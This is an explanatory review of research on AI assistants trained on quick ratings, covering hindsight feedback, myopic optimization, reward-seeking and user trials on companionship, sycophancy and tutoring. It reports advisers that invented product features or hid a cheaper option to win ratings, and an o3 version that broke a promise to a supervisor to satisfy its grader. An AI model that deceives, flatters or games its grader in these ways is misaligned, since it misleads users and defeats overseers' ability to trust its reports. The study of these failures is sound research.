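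Session ratings could fail in the same way. Suppose half of an assistant's ordinary replies have a quality of 4 and get four stars, and the other half have a quality of 2 and get two stars. One reply in 100 is flattery, with a quality of 1 and a rating of five stars. Across all replies, rating and quality correlate at 0.92. But the assistant would maximize its rating by flattering everyone, which raises the average rating from 3.02 to 5 and lowers average quality from 2.98 to 1.

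### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared an early signal with a later one. They trained language models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often wants the lowest price as well. Only the adviser can see a table describing three products, so the customer has to ask about them.

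Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to advisers from two stores, decided what to buy from each, and said which store's service it preferred. Under *immediate feedback* it based this preference on the conversations alone. Under *partial hindsight* it was first told the simulated outcome, such as whether the chosen television really had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then trained the advisers on these preferences, using 10,000 comparisons for each task.

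They scored each customer's true utility as follows:

| Customer's choice | Utility |
|---|---|
| A product without the required feature | −1 |
| No purchase | 0 |
| A product with the feature | Lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid |

A customer who buys the cheapest suitable television therefore scores 1. One who pays $1,860 when a suitable set costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

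With immediate feedback, satisfaction climbed steadily during training while utility fell sharply and ended below zero. With partial hindsight, both rose. The table shows the final results for the advisers based on Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the adviser on its own new replies, which a reward model scores, while DPO uses only the fixed set of comparisons.

| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
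|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original five-point scale. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they required, and would have done better to buy nothing. The gap between satisfaction and utility was significantly larger with PPO than with DPO. This fits the idea that more optimization pressure does more damage, since under PPO the adviser keeps producing new replies and has more chances to find ones the reward model overrates. However, the two methods also differ in other ways.

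The advisers trained on immediate feedback earned their ratings partly by inventing product features. One told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. Another had no information on whether a $953 set could play 3D movies but said it could, and the customer bought it as the cheapest option. The advisers trained with hindsight said in the first case that no set had 8K resolution, and in the second that the information about 3D was missing.

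Restaurant and course advisers based on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. The effects also extended to a separate test of factual accuracy, where average scores were 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on the shopping task with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after the same training with hindsight.

### Why a simulated outcome helps

A customer who rates an adviser right after their conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser's words influence that guess. Liang and colleagues express this with two averages. Let s be the true state of the world, including what each product can do, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Let U(s, z) be the customer's expected utility in state s, given the choice that z leads to.

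immediate value = average of U(s, z) over the states the customer believes likely

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the states the simulator considers likely

In both cases the conversation influences what the customer buys. Only in the first does it also influence how good the purchase looks.

Suppose no television in the store has 8K resolution. If the adviser falsely says that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the customer expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a utility of 0, so the lie scores higher under immediate feedback. The simulator uses the actual resolution from the product table, so the lie scores −1 and the honest answer scores higher.

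The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, but its mistakes must not depend on what the adviser said. If it wrongly reported 8K resolution one time in five, the lie would still average only −0.6. When Liang and colleagues trained the small Llama-2-7B with PPO and used it as its own simulator, utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the much larger simulator.

An adviser trained with partial hindsight can still learn to conceal information that the rater never sees. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The store had two, at $950 and $770, but the adviser mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, which gives a utility of 0.81. Partial hindsight showed the rater that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper machine also had them, so concealing the cheaper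 machine did not lower the adviser's rating. Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, which gives the rater full information, and found that it aligned satisfaction with utility.

The simulated outcome must also look far enough ahead. They prove that if a period's reward lies between a lowest and a highest value, and each later period counts for γ times the one before, then stopping after N periods changes the comparison between two advisers by at most

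γ^(N+1) × (highest − lowest) / (1 − γ)

A short horizon is enough for a purchase that either suits the customer or doesn't, but it may not be enough for a companion that people use for years. If weekly rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99 per week, the weeks after the first year can contribute up to 59 of a possible 100 points.

The method is harder to extend from shopping to loneliness because in companionship the conversation itself is what helps or harms the user. In shopping, the simulator needs only the customer's purchase, since nothing the adviser says changes a television's resolution. A simulator of later loneliness would have to take the conversation as input, and the assistant could then learn to write conversations that lead the simulator to predict a happy future.

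### Human customers

Language models supplied all the ratings used in training. To check that these ratings resembled human ones, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the model's preferred store matched the majority's every time. But ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%, and a majority vote hides differences between individuals.

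The researchers also recruited 200 people to use the finished shopping advisers. Each person needed a product with a particular feature and could ask the adviser about that feature and about prices. The adviser had generated its replies beforehand. Participants rated the service, learned whether their choice met the requirement, and rated the service again. Those who had bought something could then keep it or return it.

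| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating could not have told the two advisers apart. Among people who used the adviser trained with hindsight, those who gave higher first ratings also tended to get higher utility. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among people who used the adviser trained on immediate ratings. After that training, the ratings no longer showed how well the adviser served people, as Goodhart's law predicts.

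This is the most direct evidence that training on a proximal signal can harm the outcome it stands for. But the later signal is not very distal, because participants typically finished the whole study in about five minutes and did not receive a television. The design also made deception easy, because customers could not check the adviser's claims before choosing, as a real shopper could by reading the product page.

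### Training over a short horizon

Hindsight feedback brings later consequences into the reward. *MONA* (2025) instead limits how far ahead the optimization itself reaches. In ordinary reinforcement learning on a task with several steps, each step earns credit for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn an early step whose only use is to set up a later trick. The paper calls this multi-step reward hacking. Its remedy, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, gives each step the reward

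r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved future prospects. Nothing that happens later changes this reward.

Suppose an assistant will talk to the same user ten times. If it opens with candid advice, every session gets four stars, for a total of 40. If it opens by discouraging the user from asking anyone else, the first session gets 3.8 stars, but the user comes to depend on it and the other nine get 4.5 each, for a total of 44.3. Optimizing the total therefore favors discouraging the user, while myopic optimization, which counts only the immediate rating, favors candid advice. An overseer who understood what the discouragement was doing would rate it lower, widening the gap between 4 and 3.8. The overseer can also reward a reply that is unwelcome now but useful later, such as a suggestion to see a doctor.

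The experiments show that the method can reduce multi-step reward hacking. Hacking within a single step remains, though the paper describes it as easier to address. This matters a good deal for a session rating, because flattery can raise the rating within one conversation. The method also doesn't reward a model for pursuing a good long-term plan unless the overseer recognizes the plan as good.

A developer can keep the optimization short-sighted and still reward a distal goal, as long as the reward comes from someone's forecast of that goal and not from the result the model eventually brings about. Liang and colleagues' simulator also supplies a forecast, which the adviser can't influence by misdescribing a product.

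### Models that aim at the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its *grader* (the process that scores its outputs) will reward, and to do that even if the developers wanted something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right behavior.

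To test whether a model aims to please its grader or its users, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained copies of the model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. The documents described both preferences because a model told only about the grader's might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers also tried the test on models deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though it did less well with the model trained to please users.

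The experiment compared four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

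In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
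|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. But those describing a grader that rewards honesty almost stopped it from cheating. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

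A grader's verdict is about as proximal as a measure can be, because it arrives as soon as the model has finished. Replacing it with a more distal measure would not necessarily stop reward-seeking. If a simulator of users' later lives supplied the reward, a reward-seeking model would aim for a high score from the simulator. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that adding training cases where the proxy and the goal diverge would solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts its grader's verdicts will score well on those too.

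They considered other explanations for the trend, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the versions they tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Reward-seeking is therefore not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning, and it may depend on the amount or type of training.

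Varied training may be one reason models learn to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become the dominant strategy even if it is very rare at the start.

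A simple calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose a model has a narrow trick for each task, and each trick starts out 10,000 times as common as the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose training makes a strategy 22,000 times as common if it applies throughout, and multiplies any other strategy by 22,000 raised to the fraction of training in which it applies.

| Number of tasks | General habit grows to | Each narrow trick grows to |
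|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 220 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 11,000 |

The trick stays ahead of the general habit when there is only one task, but with 100 tasks each trick gets a hundredth of the practice, and the general habit overtakes it. A general-purpose assistant needs varied training, so its developers can't easily avoid this pressure toward the general habit. The o3 study did not test this prediction, because it compared earlier and later versions from one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

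## Trials with people who use AI systems

The people who tried the shopping advisers typically spent about five minutes on the study. Other researchers have followed real users for weeks, though rarely for more than six. Their trials help show whether an assistant that people like right after a conversation also leaves them better off later.

### A month with a relationship-seeking model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, sought a relationship with its users. They call a reply *relationship-seeking* if it shows personality or simulated emotion, claims lived experience, or shares confidences to build a bond.

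They controlled this behavior with a *steering vector* instead of written instructions. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in stages. The researchers used almost 16,000 pairs of example replies to find a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, that made relationship-seeking replies more likely when they added it at one stage and less likely when they subtracted it. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to make five versions of the model, from coldest to warmest.

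They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

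The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations.

| Measure | When | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| Likeable | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| Helpful | After each conversation | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 |
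| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | After four weeks | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | After four weeks | 0.00 (interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | After four weeks | +0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people gradually tired of them and took to the cold versions. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would overstate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. The warm versions were still ahead at the end, so the trial doesn't show that users would eventually prefer the cold ones.

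Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*, rose in every group and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Among participants who had only one session, warmth had no detectable effect on whether they expected to seek AI companionship a month later. A one-session test would have shown the appeal but not this consequence.

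Engagement and attachment both peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5 and were lower at full strength. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3 on the same scale, so a developer who made such a model slightly warmer to raise its ratings would probably increase attachment too.

They also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 28% would have shown the pattern if wanting and liking had changed independently (wanting increased in 68% of participants and liking decreased in 41%). The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

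### What the null result rules out

Participants' average emotional health at the end of the month was the same with the warmer and colder versions, to within 0.05 standard deviations either way. This interval is narrow for two groups of about 800 people. It would have been about twice as wide without adjusting for participants' answers to the same questionnaires before the trial. If warmth had really changed emotional health by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, the estimate would have been off by about four standard errors.

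The trial therefore rules out all but very small average effects over four weeks. An effect of 0.05 is at the edge of the interval, and a trial would need roughly twice as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The questionnaires themselves don't seem to be at fault, since they registered a difference between conversation topics in the same trial. But the result leaves several possibilities open:

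- Small effects could accumulate. A loss of 0.04 standard deviations in four weeks is compatible with the interval, and if the same loss recurred every four weeks, it would exceed 0.5 after a year.
- Warmth could help some people and harm others, with no change in the average.
- Both groups used an AI, so the comparison cannot show how either would have fared without one.
- The researchers set the length and number of the conversations. If attachment does harm by making people spend more time with the AI and less with friends, the trial gave it little opportunity to do so.

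Topic had a clearer effect than warmth. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters liked the model 3.9 points more than people who discussed policy. After four weeks, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower than the policy group's (interval −0.11 to −0.01). Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group ended the month in better emotional health, and those who discussed personal matters were about the same. This suggests that the personal conversations mainly failed to help, rather than doing harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session and four-week studies.

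A developer's choice between quick measures would have mattered here. Users rated personal conversations as more likeable in the first session, but over the month they rated policy conversations as more helpful by 4.3 points, in line with the later health scores. They also did not rate the warmer versions as more helpful. Users seem to have known that the more charming model was no more useful, but they could report this only in the helpfulness question.

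### Time spent with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at how much people use a chatbot. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

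People spent the most time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than people who used text, and less dependent on the chatbot. These advantages faded among heavy users.

Like other adjustments for a surrogate, this one weakens the evidence, because the voices changed how long people talked. Someone who uses the text version for six minutes a day is unusually keen, whereas six minutes is typical with the engaging voice.

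People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose month went badly for other reasons might well have talked to a chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but this is also hard to interpret because everyone in the study used a chatbot. Like Kirk and colleagues, Fang and colleagues found slightly worse results for personal topics. People assigned personal topics were lonelier at the end than people who chose their own, though also less dependent on the chatbot.

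Comparing two versions of an assistant can miss changes that both of them cause. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a model that either knew something about them or did not. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether the model was personalized. An A/B test of personalization would have missed the larger effect of repeated use.

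The study with the longest follow-up is observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more engaged with the chatbots reported lower well-being, and this difference was associated mainly with spending less time with other people in person.

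A four-week trial with fixed sessions could not detect this harm, but the survey study can't establish that chatbots caused it. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so loneliness could have come first. After they adjusted for earlier well-being and later engagement, engagement at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not return for the second survey.

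### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) measured whether users decided to act on advice, a step between a good conversation and a better life. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

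Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said that they had followed the model's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. (The model gave advice about hobbies too.) People followed it about as often when the stakes were high. Yet the conversations about problems did no more for well-being than the conversations about hobbies:

| Time | Well-being after discussing a problem, relative to hobbies | 95% interval |
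|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The scores combine ten questionnaires. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who did not, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies. People who follow advice may be more willing to change something or more eager to report good news.

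A company that tracked how often users acted on its assistant's advice would have seen a large success in this trial, despite no gain in well-being. One conversation, even with good advice, may be too little to change anyone's well-being for three weeks. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of bad advice.

The immediate result showed a harm that soon disappeared, whereas quick measures more often mislead by showing a benefit that doesn't last. Talking about a problem can be unpleasant at the time, so an assistant trained on its users' mood at the end of a session could learn to change the subject to their hobbies. In this trial, that would not have reduced their later well-being, but someone with a worrying symptom might need the unpleasant conversation.

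### Sycophantic replies

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o before anyone had measured its lasting effects. Two groups of experiments have since tested sycophancy deliberately.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either affirmed them or did not. Those who talked to the affirming model became about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

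Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), a preprint with the same title, reports that people rated its replies 9% higher in quality. Training on these ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to reconcile.

The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiment shows that two early measures conflicted, but not whether any friendship suffered. They also could not know who had been at fault in each participant's dispute, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Two further experiments found larger effects, but their participants only imagined themselves in situations where other people had judged them to be in the wrong.

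In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic model, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with a model discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. People consistently found the sycophantic model more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it.

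Outside the sessions, they did not feel better understood by other people and were no more open to being wrong. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral model, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

This is the closest result to a surrogate paradox in a trial with AI users, because satisfaction with the assistant rose while satisfaction with other people fell. However, the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs to be replicated. They also chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

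The drop may have come from users judging their friends against a listener who always agrees, rather than from their relationships getting worse. Users of the sycophantic model spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the people with the smallest gaps tended to be the least satisfied. A higher standard could still damage relationships over time if it leads people to confide in their friends less.

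Kirk and colleagues' steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, yet social health was no worse with the warmer versions, and the interval excludes a loss of more than 0.02 standard deviations. This may not conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' result, because Kirk and colleagues' questionnaires covered loneliness and the size and closeness of people's social networks, which are broader than satisfaction with recent conversations and probably slower to change. Neither trial found a difference in general mood and well-being between the more sycophantic models and the others.

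Letting users choose a style wouldn't remove the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three models without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

### An app designed for well-being

The most favorable trial tested Flourish, an app with a different purpose. Its chatbot asks students how they feel and then suggests small things to do, often with other people, such as complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 486 American students the app for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list.

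Students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among those with the app. They also did slightly better on belonging, resilience and a broad measure of flourishing. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

Early and later results agreed in this trial, and the benefit grew over time. The evidence is still modest. Most of the significant results only just passed the usual threshold, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and the researchers tested more than a dozen outcomes. People on a waiting list know they don't have the app yet, which can bias their answers. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

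A plausible reason for the agreement is that the app directs people to activities away from the chatbot. Its short-term goal, a small act of kindness or a walk, is a step toward its long-term goal, whereas a long conversation with a charming companion chatbot may not advance any long-term goal.

### Practice scores and unaided exams

Education offers the clearest reversal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with close to a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or with no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students without AI:

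| Version | Problems solved in practice | Score on the unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor that gives hints | +127% | No difference |

A practice score normally indicates what a student can do, but when the student has an AI, it indicates what the two can do together and can rise while the student learns less. It is a context-bound measure, like some in the autism trials. The exam followed the practice period, so the two measures differ more in their conditions than in their timing.

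The practice scores ranked the two versions correctly, since the tutor did better than ordinary GPT-4 on both practice and the exam. They were misleading only in the comparison with no AI, where both versions greatly improved practice scores, but the tutor had no effect on exam scores and ordinary GPT-4 lowered them. A company that compares only its own versions could always choose the better one without learning that its users would have been better off with neither.

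*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and others that found the same pattern in mathematics and reading. People performed better while they had AI help, but afterwards they did worse on tasks without it and gave up sooner.

Other trials, by contrast, have found that AI improved learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which unrestricted AI raised scores on an unaided 25-question exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while a restricted version raised them by only 0.13, which was not significant. Bastani and colleagues found that the restricted version did better, so withholding answers does not reliably protect learning. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and others in which university physics students learned more from a carefully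 designed AI tutor than from an active class, at least when tested immediately.

Whether AI helps people learn therefore seems to depend on the tool, the students and how they use it. The argument against using practice scores to measure learning holds either way. In the Turkish experiment, these scores rose whether students learned less or the same amount, so a developer could not have used them to tell which was happening.

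### Breast cancer screening, measured partway

In mammography, radiologists use the AI, but the outcomes that matter are their patients'. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody yet knows whether screening with AI will reduce deaths.

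Each of these measures is one step further along the path from a scan to a saved life. The detection rate is the share of known cancers that the radiologists found at screening, and the counts behind it show why it changed more than the next measure did. For every 100 interval cancers in the group without AI, a detection rate of 73.8% implies about 282 cancers found at screening. With AI there were 88 interval cancers, and a rate of 80.5% implies about 363. The radiologists with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 12.

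The remaining 69 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a dangerous cancer two years sooner could save a life, but the detection rate rises just as much when screening finds a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, which exposes the woman to unnecessary treatment. The fall in interval cancers suggests a benefit, and it is better evidence than the detection rate because these cancers did cause symptoms. Even so, earlier detection might not save lives if the cancers that AI catches early are ones that doctors could have treated successfully anyway.

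### Where early and later results agreed

The next table sorts the comparisons by how the quick measure and the later or broader one moved. The measures *agreed* if they moved in the same direction, *diverged* if only the quick one moved, and *reversed* if they moved in opposite directions.

| Comparison | Quick result | Later or broader result | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish app v waiting list | More positive feelings at four weeks | Less loneliness, more flourishing at six weeks | Agreed |
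| Mammography with AI v without | Detection 80.5% v 73.8% | Interval cancers down 12%, not significant; deaths unknown | Agreed so far |
| Warmer v colder model | 7.4 points more engaging | No change in emotional health at four weeks | Diverged |
| Discussing a problem v hobbies | Well-being slightly lower | No difference at two to three weeks | Diverged |
| AI tutor with hints v no AI | 127% more practice problems solved | No difference on the exam | Diverged |
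| Personal topics v policy | 3.9 points more likeable at first | Emotional health 0.06 SD lower at four weeks | Reversed |
| Sycophantic v neutral model, three weeks | More understanding and helpful | Social satisfaction 0.20 SD lower | Reversed |
| Sycophantic v other model, one conversation | Rated 9% higher in quality | Less willing to repair a conflict, measured at once | Reversed |
| Ordinary GPT-4 v no AI | 48% more practice problems solved | 17% lower on the exam | Reversed |
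| Engaging voice v text | 1.8 more minutes a day | Slightly less lonely after adjustment for time spent | Unclear |

The number of rows under each heading is a poor guide to how often quick measures mislead in general, because several teams built a sycophantic or overfriendly model after suspecting harm, and the makers of Flourish had reason to hope for good results. The reversals also vary in strength. The exam result is large, while the effect of personal topics is tiny and the fall in social satisfaction comes from one exploratory measure.

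The trials are too few, and their measures too different, to estimate a trial-level association from them. They also provide little evidence about newer assistants, because most used GPT-4o or Llama-3.1, and companies have long since released better models.

The chatbot trials mostly compared versions that differed in their instructions, steering or topic. None trained a model to raise the quick measure and then followed its users. The results are therefore evidence about whether ratings and practice scores are good surrogates when nobody is optimizing them. A model trained for weeks to raise its engagement score might learn a more effective way to do so than warmth, and no trial has yet measured how that would affect its users.

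## Proposals for what AI should be anchored to

Researchers who consider ratings and engagement poor anchors disagree about what should replace them. Some want developers to train on outcomes that appear weeks or months after a conversation. Others look for better quick measures, or would keep objectives short-term and have people judge each step. None of the papers making these proposals reports a trial in which people used an assistant trained as proposed.

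### Training for later outcomes

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should be aligned with a longer horizon in mind. They define *alignment myopia* as a narrow focus on what users prefer now, with too little attention to later consequences. The researchers, most of them at Google, contrast AI's immediate benefits with possible long-term harm to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. For example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first but gradually eroded expertise. Other harms they list, such as damage to collective memory, are so far warnings. They acknowledge that how developers train models is only one cause of such harms.

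A longer horizon is not enough by itself. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender platforms made the same change when they moved from clicks to "long-term value", which they mostly defined as retention. Retention is measured later than clicks but is hardly any closer to users' well-being.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode and train and evaluate it for long-term well-being. The user would also pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does as it is told, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges the user. Days or weeks later, the company would ask willing users about regret or progress toward their goals. It would use the answers first for evaluation, and for training only "where validated".

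Both groups acknowledge that it is hard to tell which replies led to a delayed outcome, and Anderson and colleagues expect training to drift toward whatever signal is plentiful.

Delayed feedback is noisy. Suppose one assistant raises users' life satisfaction a month later by 0.05 standard deviations more than another does. A randomly chosen user of the better assistant will report higher satisfaction than a randomly chosen user of the other only 51.4% of the time. If the assistants instead differ by 0.5 standard deviations in session ratings, the figure is 64%. With a randomized trial, researchers can average out the noise over thousands of people and attribute the effect to a version of the assistant, but they still can't identify which replies were responsible.

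Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that might help, with very different costs. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer seems fine on its own, but weeks of them can delay the user's honest assessment of the situation.

- The cheapest signal scores each reply for behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would still have to check these scores against later outcomes.
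- A more expensive one is a *value model*, which predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from the part that has already taken place.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations by how they turned out, which means collecting outcomes over time.

A value model can be used to divide credit among replies by rewarding each one for how much it changes the predicted follow-up score. Suppose the model predicts a score of 5 from the user's opening message, 6 after the assistant's first reply and 4 after its second. The assistant gives a third and final reply, and weeks later the user reports a 7. The replies get rewards of +1, −2 and +3, for a total of 2, which is the real score minus the opening prediction. The assistant cannot affect the opening prediction, so it can raise its total only by raising the real score. If the predictions are poor, the wrong replies get credit, but the assistant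 is still trained to raise the real score.

Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique, *potential-based shaping*, doesn't help with choosing the right outcome. It also loses its guarantee if the user never answers the follow-up and the company substitutes the value model's last prediction, because the assistant then gains by raising that prediction.

Anderson and colleagues respond to two possible objections, that an assistant trained for well-being would annoy people and that follow-ups are too unreliable and intrusive to train on. They reply to the first that the mode would be optional and would leave the ordinary assistant in place for tasks such as coding. On the second, they accept that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy, but argue that companies already optimize for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a good argument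 for collecting follow-ups but a weaker one for training on them, since a company can audit engagement without making the follow-up score a new target. An optional mode would also reach only the people who choose it, and when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three models, 55% picked the sycophantic one.

Another objection is that companies could fix these problems through product design, such as reminders to take a break, without changing how they train models. Anderson and colleagues support such features but expect them to conflict with a model whose training still rewards approval.

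### Quick stand-ins for flourishing

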